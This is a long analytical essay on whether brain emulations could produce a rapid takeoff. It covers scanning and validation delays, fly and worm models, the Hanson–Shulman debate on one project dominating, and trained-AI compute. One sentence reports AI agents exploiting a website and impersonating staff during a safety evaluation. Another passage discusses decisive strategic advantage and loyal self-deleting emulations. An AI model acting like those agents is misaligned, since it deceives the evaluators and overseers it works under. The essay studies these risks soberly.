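The most obvious reason to scan again is that the first scan missed something. For example, an emulation might learn badly because its makers never labelled a protein that controls how synapses strengthen. Whether they can fix such a problem without a new brain depends on what they kept. If they stored the raw images, they can trace them again with better software. If they kept the stained sections or expanded gels, they may be able to re-image them, and perhaps add the missing label. But machines that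 mill away or dissolve each layer, including the fastest method in the table above, leave no tissue to re-examine. Payne also expects projects to save storage by compressing and simplifying images as they arrive, which could discard important details. In the worst case, the project has to start again with a different brain.

Repeating the scan once would only delay the takeoff further. The takeoff itself would be slower if the improvements depended on new scans. For example, emulated researchers might design a better neuron model that requires measurements nobody took the first time. Each round of improvement would then take at least as long as the scan, perhaps a year for a whole brain or a few weeks if a small piece of tissue is enough.

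A project might also want many templates (the people whose brains it scans), so that its researchers don't all overlook the same mistakes. With 16,000 of the hypothetical microscopes, scanning 100 people would take a century. Doing it in a year would require 1.6 million microscopes. If each additional scan cost tens of billions of dollars, the total would be trillions.

Training copies of one person in different subjects would be cheaper than scanning more people. A detailed emulation on current chips could run at an estimated maximum of five times real time, so five years of study would take one year, about as long as scanning someone who already had the training. Computing for that year would cost a few hundred million dollars at current chip prices, a small fraction of Schons's estimate for another scan. The project could then copy the trained version. This would produce a variety of skills,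 but less variety in temperament and judgment than scanning different people.

Schons raises a more basic difficulty. He expects the first human emulations to be generic models, without any particular person's memories or personality, because researchers will build them from many people's data. A generic model could be copied as easily as any other file, but it wouldn't have a scientist's training. To get a workforce of experienced researchers, the project would have to educate the model or scan an expert accurately enough to preserve what that person knew. It could only find out whether a scan was accurate enough by running the emulation and watching how it behaved.

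## How long does it take to show that an emulation works?

An hour of conversation would show whether a first emulation can think and talk. A team that wants emulated researchers also has to know whether the emulation can still learn a year later, and that takes much longer to find out.

### What testers would compare

Zanichelli and colleagues describe two basic tests of a brain model. Researchers can hold back part of their recordings from a living brain and see whether the model predicts that part. They can also connect the model to a simulated body and compare its behaviour with the animal's. A stricter test is to switch off a neuron in both the animal and the model and see whether both change in the same way. A model that only imitates normal activity will often fail this test.

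A language model trained on someone's diary illustrates the danger of imitation. It could copy the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation would recall the event or say that it didn't remember it.

The tests also have to cover very different lengths of time. Signals pass between neurons in milliseconds, and some changes in a synapse fade within seconds. Lasting changes in a synapse's strength, which memory depends on, develop over minutes to hours, and synapses grow and disappear over days to weeks. Zanichelli and colleagues rate learning in brain models on a scale that runs from seconds through days to years.

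There is no agreed standard for showing that an emulation works. Schons favours an "embodied" Turing test, which every current model fails. A model passes if observers can't tell its simulated body from a recording of the real animal.

A human emulation would raise a further problem, because scanning destroys the brain and leaves nobody to compare the emulation with. Testers would have to rely on earlier records, such as those of the person's memories, skills and habits, and on the opinion of people who knew the person. They would have almost no neural recordings, since implanted electrodes follow at most about a thousand of a person's 86 billion neurons. Because brain activity is chaotic, the emulation could not be expected to match the person moment by moment, so testers could only judge whether it behaved as that person might have.

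### Why learning is harder to check than firing

Scientists have decades of experience with the equations for how a neuron fires. They know much less about how a neuron's connections change over hours and days, and current instruments can't easily show these changes. Microscopes need dead tissue to show a synapse in detail, so they can capture each synapse at only one moment. Instruments that record living neurons show them firing but not the molecular changes inside their synapses.

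To work around this, researchers can grow many similar neurons in dishes, stimulate them in the same way, and preserve some after a minute, others after an hour and others after a day. They then have to use pictures of different synapses to infer how one synapse would have changed. Nobody knows how many measurements a full set of learning rules would take. A million measurements might cost about $100 million, and a hundred million perhaps $5 to $10 billion. Neurons in a dish may also behave differently from neurons in a brain.

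Small errors in the learning rules could matter a lot. People who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, which suggests that moment-to-moment thought tolerates some damage. Learning seems more delicate, since both benzodiazepines (a common class of sedatives) and lack of sleep interfere with forming new memories. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore seem normal on its first day but, after some months, resemble someone taking the wrong medication.

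### The worm after forty years

Forty years after biologists mapped the roundworm *C. elegans*, nobody has a faithful emulation of it, although several teams have tried.

The open-source OpenWorm project, which began in 2011, combined the worm's wiring with models of its cells and body. Its simulated worm can crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass only from the nervous system to the body. In BAAIWorm, published in 2024, signals pass both ways, and the simulated worm senses a chemical and moves towards it in a realistic zigzag. The developers checked five of its neurons against electrical recordings from real cells, and compared the whole network's activity with recordings from living worms. But the model includes only 136 neurons, and its synapses don't change with experience. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes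 it as a model of one kind of behaviour, not a complete digital twin.

Another approach is to train an artificial neural network to predict the worm's neural activity without modelling the biology. Quilee Simeon and colleagues did this in 2024 with recordings from 284 worms. Their predictions stayed accurate for up to about 20 seconds. Extending them to around two minutes would take roughly 30 times as much data, or recordings from about 8,400 worms.

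The worm's neurons are hard to record. According to Schons, its head swings nearly twice its own width every second as it crawls. The best recordings capture about half of its neurons when it is held still and less than a third when it moves freely. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) presents a model that predicts the worm's movements from its neural activity. Because each experiment had recorded only some of the neurons, the model treats each neuron as independent of the others once the worm's behaviour is known. This simplification is useful for prediction but leaves out the causal links that an emulation has to copy.

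The wiring diagram is incomplete too. Researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the routes the wiring suggested, partly because neurons also release chemicals that travel outside the synapses. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm simulation yet includes the most important group of these chemicals, the neuropeptides.

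The lack of a working emulation of the worm C. elegans is strong evidence that a map of the brain and a fast computer aren't enough. The worm's researchers have had both for many years, and better hardware would hardly help them. Critics often cite the worm to argue that emulation won't work, but it is weak evidence about what a well-funded project could do. OpenWorm listed only about 125 contributors after a decade, and most of the worm's neurons don't fire the way human ones do.

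### Flies that walk, and what that proves

Fruit fly models have advanced much faster. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of more than 127,000 neurons from the wiring of an adult fly's brain. They adjusted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse, to make a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts respond correctly to the taste of sugar. The model then matched 91% of 164 experimental results, mostly about feeding and grooming. It has no spontaneous activity, so most of the simulated brain is silent at any time.

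In March 2026, Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly and released a video of the simulated fly walking to food, stopping to groom itself and eating. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team connected Shiu's brain model to an existing simulated body. A few of the model's output neurons determine the action, such as turning left, and separate software trained to imitate real flies moves the legs. The team set by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body. The simulated fly's vision has little influence on its behavior, and the model largely lacks learning.

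Two weeks later, a team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington showed that a realistic walk proves little about whether an emulation works. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, they connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body, trained software to translate between the two, and got the fly to walk. Almost any network can drive a body if the software connecting them is trained enough. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the company's fly was not a full copy.

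A better test would use no training and compare the real wiring with scrambled wiring. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) did both. The team built a network of 172,433 neurons from one fly's brain and nerve cord, kept Shiu's published settings, and used fixed rules to connect it to a body. The simulated fly had to find 32 sources of odour behind obstacles, and it reached 95% of them. When the team shuffled which neurons connected to which, while keeping the number and type of each neuron's connections, the fly reached 18%. When they replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off, it reached 2%. So the behaviour depended on both the measured wiring and feedback from the senses.

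The team also tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already know, and wrote down in advance what would count as a pass. Seven passed. Some failures had clear causes. For example, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump failed to activate the jumping muscle because the real connection is partly electrical, and the wiring map doesn't record electrical connections. A pass did not always mean that the simulated fly moved like a real one. The neuron DNa02 passed because it drove the legs on its own side harder, but this turns the simulated body away from that side, while a real fly turns towards it.

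The results for memory were worse. In a real fly, 5 to 10% of the cells that store memories of smells respond to any one odour, which lets the fly tell odours apart. In the unadjusted model 68% responded, and mostly the same cells responded to different odours. This was partly because software had misclassified a neuron that normally quietens these cells as one that excites them. The model could link a particular odour with something to avoid only after the team had cut the output of another class of neurons to 15% of its original strength. The team knew to make this correction because biologists had already measured the correct response in living flies. Nobody has comparable measurements for most of the human brain.

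*FlyHack* (2026) studies a model of the fly's visual system with 734 fitted parameters. It examines how much a conclusion about the circuit changes when researchers use a different comparison model, intervention or trained copy. A human emulation would have vastly more parameters to fit, and therefore many more ways to produce the right output through the wrong mechanism.

### Six months, or the late 2040s

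Suppose that very capable AI already exists, and that it can design the experiments, write the software and trace the neurons. Three stages of laboratory work would still take time:

1. **Neuron experiments, 3 to 12 months.** A batch of human neurons takes one to three months to mature in a dish. Researchers need at least two batches, one to work out the learning rules and another to check them.
2. **A mouse test, 2 to 4 months.** The project scans a mouse, emulates it and compares its behaviour with that of real mice. This leaves time for perhaps one or two repeats.
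3. **A human scan, 2 to 4 months.** This assumes that the project has spent around $10 billion on equipment so that it can process the whole brain in parallel.

The shortest times add up to seven months, and a little overlap could bring the total down to about six. But that requires almost everything to work the first time. It would more likely take over a year, and a careful team might also want to test a monkey emulation. The schedule ends when the scan is ready, so it includes no time for testing the human emulation.

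AI might replace some of the neuron experiments with simulations of the molecules inside a synapse. A powerful computer now takes about ten days to simulate ten seconds of one chemical pathway in a single synapse, and lasting changes in a synapse take minutes to hours to develop. Better algorithms could reduce the computing time enormously, but the project would still need at least one batch of real neurons to check the result.

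Failed tests could take up more time than any single stage. One participant in the online discussion *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* said that when a simulation disagrees with an experiment, the fault could be in the software, the scan or the biological data. AI assistants could check all of these at once. If the assistants found nothing, the researchers would have to work out what they had left out of the model. The participant worried that a project might instead keep adjusting parameters until a bad model fitted.

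Another suggestion in the discussion was to practise on organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory. Researchers could record one's activity while it was alive, then slice it, scan it and see whether a simulation reproduced that activity. This would quickly test the scanning and the software, but an organoid has no behaviour or memory to check.

Without such capable AI, Schons expects a much longer wait. He thinks a good emulation of a fly or a larval fish could arrive within three to eight years. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse model might follow in the 2030s and a first human model by the late 2040s. He calls these dates optimistic and says the human model could easily slip by 20 to 50 years. He expects AI to speed up some parts of the work greatly, but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps.

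The two estimates differ mainly in their assumptions. Much of Schons's schedule probably reflects the time needed to raise money, train people and build equipment, since fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The shorter schedule is for a project that has all the money it needs and uses AI to do the thinking. Even then, growing neurons and preparing tissue take months.

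### What a "fully understood" method would already include

The argument for a fast takeoff usually assumes that researchers already understand how to emulate a brain. How much work remains depends on what they understand. In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum asks which properties of the brain's parts an emulation has to copy, and whether the wiring alone is enough. Researchers would have to answer these questions before they could say they fully understood their method.

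| What researchers already have | Laboratory work left before the first human emulation |
|---|---|
| A map of the wiring and basic equations for firing | About 6 to 20 months |
| Correct rules for how neurons fire and learn | 4 to 8 months |
| A method that works on mice | 2 to 4 months |
| A method that works on people | None, because one already exists |

If "fully understood" has its strongest meaning, the argument assumes that nearly all of the validation is already done, so objections about how long it takes don't apply to the first emulation. That is a large assumption, because researchers can't learn from emulating a mouse whether the method preserves language or a physicist's training. They could be confident about those only after emulating a person.

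Even a proven method could produce a bad copy, so each new scan would need its own tests. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) compares maps of the circuit a fly uses to keep its sense of direction. Differences in how researchers reconstructed the circuit changed the maps about as much as differences between individual flies did, and were enough to break models trained on it. If the same were true of people, an emulation could differ from the person it copied as much as one person differs from another.

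### Why testing recurs

A project needs only one good scan before it can start copying, but it has to validate each new version of the emulation because a test result applies only to the version tested. If emulated researchers rewrite the software to use half the computing power, somebody has to check that the new version still thinks and learns properly. Improvements that build on that version may have to wait for the result.

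How long each check takes depends on what has changed. Some changes, such as moving the emulation to a different chip, shouldn't alter what it computes. To check such a change, testers can load the same saved state into the old and new versions, run both briefly and compare the results. They can do this for millions of saved states at once, without using a living brain.

If the engineers leave out some biological detail, they can still check the new version against the old one, but a short comparison is no longer enough. An error too small to notice in a second could build up over months of learning, so they have to run the new version through those months.

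Other changes require new biological data. Suppose the emulations forget things too quickly and the engineers suspect that the rule for strengthening synapses is wrong. Comparing the emulation with earlier versions won't help, since they all have the same fault. The engineers need to measure living neurons again, which grow at the same speed however fast the computers are.

| What each change requires | At 5 times real time | At 1,000 times | Ten changes in a row, at 5 times |
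|---|---|---|---|
| A simulated week | 1.4 days | 10 minutes | 2 weeks |
| A simulated year | 73 days | under 9 hours | 2 years |
| A new batch of living neurons | 1 to 3 months | 1 to 3 months | 10 to 30 months |

A detailed emulation on present chips could run at roughly five times real time at most, as estimated earlier. If each doubling of efficiency required a simulated year of tests, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold gain, would take at least two years at that speed. That is too slow for a takeoff lasting days to months, however many researchers the project employs. At 1,000 times real time, the same tests would take less than four days. If the first emulation ran at a tenth of human speed, as Miller expected, one simulated year would take ten years.

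Changes meant to make an emulation cleverer are harder to test than changes meant to make it cheaper to run, because there is no longer a person whose behaviour it should match. Testers could check whether it solves harder problems, but they would find it harder to tell whether a strange new opinion was an insight or a sign that something had gone wrong.

### Testing copies in parallel

The best reply to all this is that an emulation is much easier to test than a person. A project can try ten changes at once, each on its own copy, or put them all into one copy and look for the cause only if something goes wrong. If a copy breaks down, the project can restore it from a saved state.

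Parallel testing is especially good at finding rare failures. If a change causes a breakdown in 1% of copies within a simulated year, the project would have to run about 300 copies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. At five times real time and $40,000 an hour, each copy would cost about $70 million, or $21 billion for all 300. They would also need six million chips, about 15% of the world's supply. Testing on this scale becomes practical only when emulations are much cheaper.

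But running more copies doesn't make slow failures appear sooner, because a fault that takes a simulated year to show takes that long in every copy. Saved states help a little, since testers can take a copy that has already lived for ten years under the old software and start it on the new version. This tests whether the new version can run an experienced mind, but not how ten years under the new version would affect one.

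A project could also adopt each change after a quick test, run the long test in the background and go back to an earlier version if a problem appeared. This would remove most of the delay when changes turn out to be sound, but a faulty change could set the project back a long way. If the project adopted one change a week and each long test took 73 days, it would have built about ten more versions on top of the faulty one by the time it found the problem. It would also have to recheck the research those emulations had done, including any tests they had run on each other.

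The project could also avoid the wait by running each working copy only briefly. It could start a fresh copy of a trained researcher, let it work for a simulated week, save its notes and then start again from the original state. The software would need to stay reliable for only a simulated week, which takes 1.4 days to test at five times real time. But no copy would ever gain more than a week's experience, and each new one would have to learn from notes what the last had discovered. That may be good enough for optimising code, where a program can check the result. It would work less well for problems that take a researcher months to absorb. The project could produce a more efficient version of its emulations every few days, but a change meant to improve how they learn over months would still need the long test.

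## Would the gains stay with one project or spread through the economy?

A project that kept making its emulations cheaper would leave its rivals behind, unless they learned the same methods or could hire its emulations. Hanson expected both to happen, so that the whole world economy would grow faster. Shulman expected the first successful project to keep its emulations for its own use and pull ahead of everyone else.

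### Hanson's race

"Emulations Go Foom", which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, begins with a race to build the first emulation. Exclusive rights to an emulation that costs less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. If the prize is $5 trillion, a 1% chance of winning it is worth $50 billion. Hanson doubts that investors would ever risk a trillion dollars on such odds, but he expects dozens of groups to try once an attempt costs less than a billion. Most would run out of money within a decade, and their failures would show others what to avoid. Eventually one group would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative.

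News of the first project's success would bring its competitors much more money. Hanson couldn't imagine many different ways of emulating a brain, so he thought the leader could hardly be much more than a year ahead. The leader would spend that time cutting costs. Sales would begin when an emulation cost substantially less than the human workers it could replace. For example, an emulated lawyer working at twice human speed would have to cost substantially less than two human lawyers.

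Selling would make leaks more likely, but Hanson thought the revenue would be irresistible. The first team to emulate a brain might not be the first to sell, or the first to reach very low costs, because the later stages depend on suppliers, regulators and thousands of production details. As emulations spread, their owners would put the fastest ones to work on problems such as chip design, and the economy would settle into a faster rate of growth. The winners might make trillions, and a leading nation might become as dominant as Britain once was, but Hanson saw no way for either to take over the world.

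Hanson's main example is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better tools, then use those to build even better ones. In 1968 his group demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

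He also argued that the largest leads in history arose when others couldn't copy the leader's innovations. Chimpanzees couldn't copy the innovations in human brains, whereas people could copy farming and industry from their neighbours. Yudkowsky answered that humans couldn't use an AI's improved thinking software either. That reply is weaker for emulations, since a rival with similar emulations could use much of the same software.

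### An economy that doubles every month

Hanson based his growth estimate on two earlier transitions, which he described in 2008 in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*.

| Era | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |

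He inferred that another such transition would bring a doubling time of "a week to a month", but dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives three months and about three weeks. The shorter figures probably come from the statistical work in Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). His preferred model treats the world as still partway through the industrial transition, with an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years, which makes the next doubling time 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Another model in the paper fits the data almost as well and gives anything from about 18 days to four years.

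Two transitions are very little evidence. If the industrial era lasted as many doublings as either earlier era, the preferred model would put the next transition in 1976 or 1996. The abstract of a later version, *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, says only that the record "weakly suggests" a much faster era within a century. The same history can also look like continuous acceleration, as in Paul Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth*. The doubling times he lists since the year 0 fall from 1,000 years to 600, 200, 100 and eventually 15, but rise again after 1975.

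Hanson also gave economic reasons for expecting emulations to speed up growth. Factories could make workers much faster than families can raise and train them. He thought this alone could double or quadruple growth rates. The cost of a worker would fall as fast as the cost of computing. A growing economy would also use more computers, and so would improve them faster.

Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* adds an estimate of how quickly machines could copy themselves. Some 3D printers can make half their own parts in three days. A printer could copy itself in about a week if the other half took equally long, or in about five weeks if it took ten times as long. For the rest of the book, Hanson assumes the economy doubles every month.

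The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book on Econlib, called this its "single craziest claim". He expected hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning rules, scarce resources and any essential task that emulations did badly and slower humans had to finish. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled today's growth rate. Hanson had answered a similar worry at a conference, saying in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson, 2012) that growth would be slower if society couldn't adapt to such rapid change. So his estimate assumes that people and institutions find ways around the bottlenecks. The 3D printer example doesn't show that they would, because a printer that copies itself in a week still needs somebody to supply the metal, power and land for the copies.

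If Hanson is right, though, the change would still be extremely abrupt by ordinary standards. The economist Arnold Kling explained on Econlib (2008) that monthly doubling means producing twice as many real goods and services every month. After a year, output would be 4,096 times higher, whereas the world's capacity to run AI has recently grown about 2.6-fold a year. In the gentler version that IEEE Spectrum published, the economy starts doubling annually within three years of the first noticeable change, then may grow a millionfold in the next two years. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later restatement in which the transition lasts roughly a decade and the economy then doubles every few months or faster. Yudkowsky said of the slower possibilities that any sufficiently slow intelligence explosion is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity.

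### How one project might pull away

In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman thought the leading project would gain more by using its emulations for research than by selling them. Once an emulated engineer cost less than a human one, the project could do research more cheaply than anyone else, and that research would make its emulations cheaper still. It would then need more computers to expand its research, but not more experts.

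A government could give a project a large share of the country's server farms. Shulman thought any government that found out about a private project would seize it, and that governments were even less likely to leave one alone than to let private citizens own nuclear missiles. A project that stayed hidden could have its emulations write books, music and computer games, and sell these works through an ordinary company. It could also secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives and prove its success by producing a complex original text almost instantly.

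Some of this is out of date because ordinary language models now write long texts in seconds. The demonstration would convince nobody, and emulated novelists would face very cheap competition. Seizure by a state is still the more plausible way to obtain a lot of hardware.

Hanson objected that Shulman had overlooked opportunity cost, the income an owner gives up by using something instead of selling it. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $20 an hour to run and other firms would pay $200 an hour for its time. Each hour it spends on internal research then costs the project $200 in lost income, as much as a rival would pay to rent the engineer. Yudkowsky replied that the leading project gets its emulations "wholesale instead of retail". Hanson answered that if buying from oneself were such an advantage, firms would form huge cooperatives, and that conglomerates usually do worse than smaller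 firms.

Hanson's argument works if rivals can rent the emulated engineer. If the leader refuses to sell, it gets 50,000 hours of emulated engineering for $1 million, while a rival that pays human engineers $200 an hour gets 5,000 hours for the same amount. Refusing also gives up income, so the leader has to expect the research to be worth more than the sales. Shulman thought it would be worth more, because selling emulations would expose the method and competition would then drive down the price. Yudkowsky added that many software companies keep their code private and sell only the service. A company doing that could earn some money while refusing to work for its rivals.

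Miller raised a different objection, that the leader would have no special advantage in raising money. If investors expected a second firm to make a profit eventually, they would lend it whatever it needed to catch up. Shulman replied that this requires secure contracts and property rights, which might not survive the arrival of emulations. A borrower that became powerful enough could refuse to repay. Even with secure contracts, money might not save the second firm much time. If finding the method took a year of experiments, the firm would still be a year behind even if it borrowed billions.

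### Secrets and loyalty

How long the leading project could stay ahead depends partly on how well it keeps its secrets. Shulman noted that companies such as Google often protect technical secrets for months. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, leaked to the Soviet Union partly because some of its scientists sympathised with communism, but it kept its secrets from Nazi Germany much better. Shulman inferred that secrecy depends on whether the staff share the project's aims. Hanson claimed only that human projects leak far more than humans ever leaked to chimpanzees, not that projects can't keep secrets.

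Emulations would create a new kind of leak, because a rival that stole an emulated researcher would get both the software and a trained expert who remembered how the project worked. In his 2012 talk, Hanson expected people to be obsessed with "mind theft", since a thief could put a stolen copy to work against its original. At 3.5 petabytes, the detailed emulation estimated earlier would be awkward to steal. A version compressed to one byte per synapse would take up 170 terabytes, or about six large hard disks. So the savings that strengthened the leader would also make its emulations easier to steal and cheaper for the thief to run.

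To prevent leaks, Shulman proposed scanning loyal people and copying them. The project could test copies in staged situations, inspect their software, and regularly replace working copies, before their loyalties drifted, with fresh ones from a saved state. Hanson thought a company would instead choose people for their sanity and skill. He doubted that copies would stay united, since twins fight and ideological movements split.

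Shulman developed the idea in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He used "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations willing to be deleted for the sake of shared aims. He cited a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. People with such views might not regard deletion as death if another copy carried on. A group like this could also keep its best methods to itself without relying on patents. Some methods might work only on copies of one person, so stealing them would be of little use without a copy of that person.

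Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that people share values more closely within a team or firm than across a nation or the world. Resetting everyone to one saved state would also erase what copies had learned while adapting to different jobs, and nobody could merge their experience into a single mind.

Shulman's best reply to Hanson starts from Hanson's own scenario. In "Evicting", a 2008 post, Shulman imagined millions of copies of Alice, a programmer, who are all about to lose their jobs to a newer model and can't pay for their hardware without work. If the Alices accept deletion peacefully, emulations are obedient enough to serve a single ruling project. If they resist, Hanson can't assume that their human owners will keep their wealth. Hanson later answered that an emulation could agree to such terms before its owners copied it, and that property rights and contracts would secure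 most of the cooperation. His reply shows that emulations might not need total devotion to one cause, but his economy would still depend on someone reliably enforcing those contracts when millions of people who signed them change their minds.

### A first emulation that costs billions

Hanson and Shulman concentrated on what happens once emulations are cheap. Miller's "Billion Dollar Bots" covers the years before that. He expected someone to build the first emulation at a loss, for the prestige. A group with $300 million could rent perhaps $3 billion worth of computers for 1,000 hours. If the emulation ran at a tenth of human speed, it would experience about four days in that time. At today's $2 per chip per hour, the same money would rent 150,000 H100s for as long, over seven times the number estimated earlier for one detailed emulation.

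Four days of slow thought would show that the method worked, though it would produce no useful research. Everyone could then see that cheaper computers would eventually make emulations affordable. Miller thought this expectation would change the world years before emulations did. Governments might spend trillions on rival projects. He feared that the American and Chinese militaries would both take dangerous shortcuts, even if both preferred to go slowly.

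There could be many years of warning. By the earlier estimate, cheaper chips alone would take until about 2048 to bring the cost of an emulation down to $1 million a year. Even if better software cut the cost tenfold, it would take about 13 years. But there would be little or no warning if neuroscience were the last obstacle and the first emulation were already cheap.

Miller's scenario makes a surprise takeover by a secret company less likely. It also makes Hanson's open market less likely, because governments that had seen emulations coming for a decade would probably not leave them to private firms. A state would then be the most likely leader, since it could command far more hardware and would have less need to sell anything.

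### What a year's lead is worth

If the leader's capability doubles every D months and a rival is L months behind, the leader is 2^(L/D) times as capable. A one-year lead makes the leader twice as capable if capability doubles yearly, and 4,096 times as capable if it doubles monthly. Hanson's own figures, a lead of up to a year and an economy that doubles monthly, therefore seem to support Shulman, who argued in his 2010 paper that when economies double in weeks, a growth advantage could quickly make one nation dominant.

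However, Hanson's monthly doubling describes an economy already full of emulations, after the method has spread. During the first year there would be few emulations, and growth would be much slower. Shulman's scenario requires the leader to own enough hardware to grow that fast alone. If each emulation needs 20,000 H100s, a state that seized half the world's AI chips today could run 1,000 emulations, which would do the thinking of at most about 5,000 people. If each needs only 15, the state could run about 1.3 million. Whether one project could keep its lead therefore depends heavily on how much computing an emulation needs.

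In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book, a participant cited Christiano's estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even then, it would produce only as much as $10 trillion of ordinary spending, a modest share of world output. The participant objected that a project might need to overpower only the world's armies. Christiano replied that governments would be more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let the firm steal theirs. But he allowed that a sudden change in what resources are worth could take a company from 0.01% of the world's wealth to 90%. A secret breakthrough that let ordinary server farms do the work of vast numbers of researchers would be such a change.

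One side could still dominate after a slower takeoff, as *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues from historical cases. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models two competing economies. The model assumes that AI can replace any human worker, which suits cheap emulations too. In some simulations, knowledge spreads and the follower catches up. In others, the leader earns more, buys more hardware and widens the gap, even without an intelligence explosion.

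The follower's chances of preventing lasting dominance depend on what drives it. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a shorter article on the report, describes simulations in which the follower tries to cut the leader off once the leader's income is five times its own. This works in over 90% of the cases driven by investment, but in only 12% of those driven by an intelligence explosion. Acting earlier works better in both, but the follower can do so only if it knows that the leader has emulations.

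## Does the argument hold for AI that is not copied from a brain?

Trained AI already has many of the properties that emulations have in the argument. A trained model is a program that learns from data by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, during a long computation called a training run. Its owner can copy the file, run the copies side by side and set them to work on AI research. Its makers don't need to slice a brain to build it, or grow neurons in a dish to discover how it learns, because they wrote the learning rule themselves.

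Testing is also easier in some ways. A new AI model only has to be good at its work, whereas an emulation has to behave as a particular person would. If the model works at 30 times human speed, testers can watch it do a year's work in 12 days. They still have to find out whether it is safe, and the tests can go wrong. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an incident from October 2026 in which AI agents tried to exploit the group's website and impersonated its staff during another organisation's safety evaluation.

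### What takes the place of the scan

*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines two delays that trained AI does face. Training a system from scratch takes months, and improving the algorithms often requires experiments that use a lot of computing power.

Developers can choose how long to train. A longer run does more computation, but to finish by the same date it has to start earlier, with older chips and algorithms. Epoch AI uses this trade-off to estimate the longest sensible run. In a simple version, a run of length T with a fixed end date does effective computation proportional to T·e^(−gT), where g is the combined growth rate from better chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms. The best length is then T = 1/g. If the combined growth is tenfold a year, g is 2.3 per year and the best run lasts about five months.

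Now suppose the stock of chips stays fixed and automated researchers improve algorithms eight times as fast as people have. If training efficiency used to double every six months, it would now double about every three weeks, and the best length for a training run would be about a month. So training, unlike growing neurons, doesn't set a fixed minimum time for each round of improvement. But a shorter run on the same chips does less computation, which offsets part of the gain from better algorithms.

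### The 2010 prediction, tested on AI

Shulman and Sandberg predicted that if the software came early, hardware would be scarce and progress gradual. Much of what has happened since fits that prediction. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Companies trained larger models as they found the money, and each was somewhat better than the last. It took three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, and another three to reach o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

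Their evidence about hardware holds up less well today. In 2010 they found only a weak link between better hardware and better AI. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) assumes that half of recent AI progress came from using more computing power.

The term "hardware-limited" also needs some qualification, because the final training run accounts for a small part of spending on computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that 9.6% of it went to the final training runs for its released models. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. OpenAI could in principle have trained a model several times larger if it had given up its experiments, but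 it would have known much less about how to train it.

### Training chips can run many copies

A project that has barely enough computing power to run one emulation can't run a second. Trained AI is different because training a model takes far more computation than running it, so the hardware used for training can run many copies.

Davidson and Houlden suppose, in a calculation they call very rough, that an AI able to automate AI research takes 10^28 operations to train. Completing that training in five months requires a machine that performs about 7 × 10^20 operations per second. If each copy of the AI needs 10^15 operations per second to think at human speed, the same machine can run about 730,000 copies as soon as training ends. So a company can be short of hardware throughout training and still have a large overhang once it finishes.

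Copies of a trained model also need less hardware because they can share weights. In Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6, a leading open model, the weights fill 500 gigabytes, about a 7,000th of the 3.5 petabytes estimated for a detailed emulation. A rack of 72 chips reads those weights from memory once and uses them for every conversation it is handling. With short requests, the rack can handle about 870 conversations at once before the speed of its arithmetic becomes the limit. The number falls to 130 with requests of 25,000 tokens (word fragments). Emulations couldn't share memory this way, because each one's synapses would change with its own experience. AI models that kept learning by changing their weights would also lose much of the saving.

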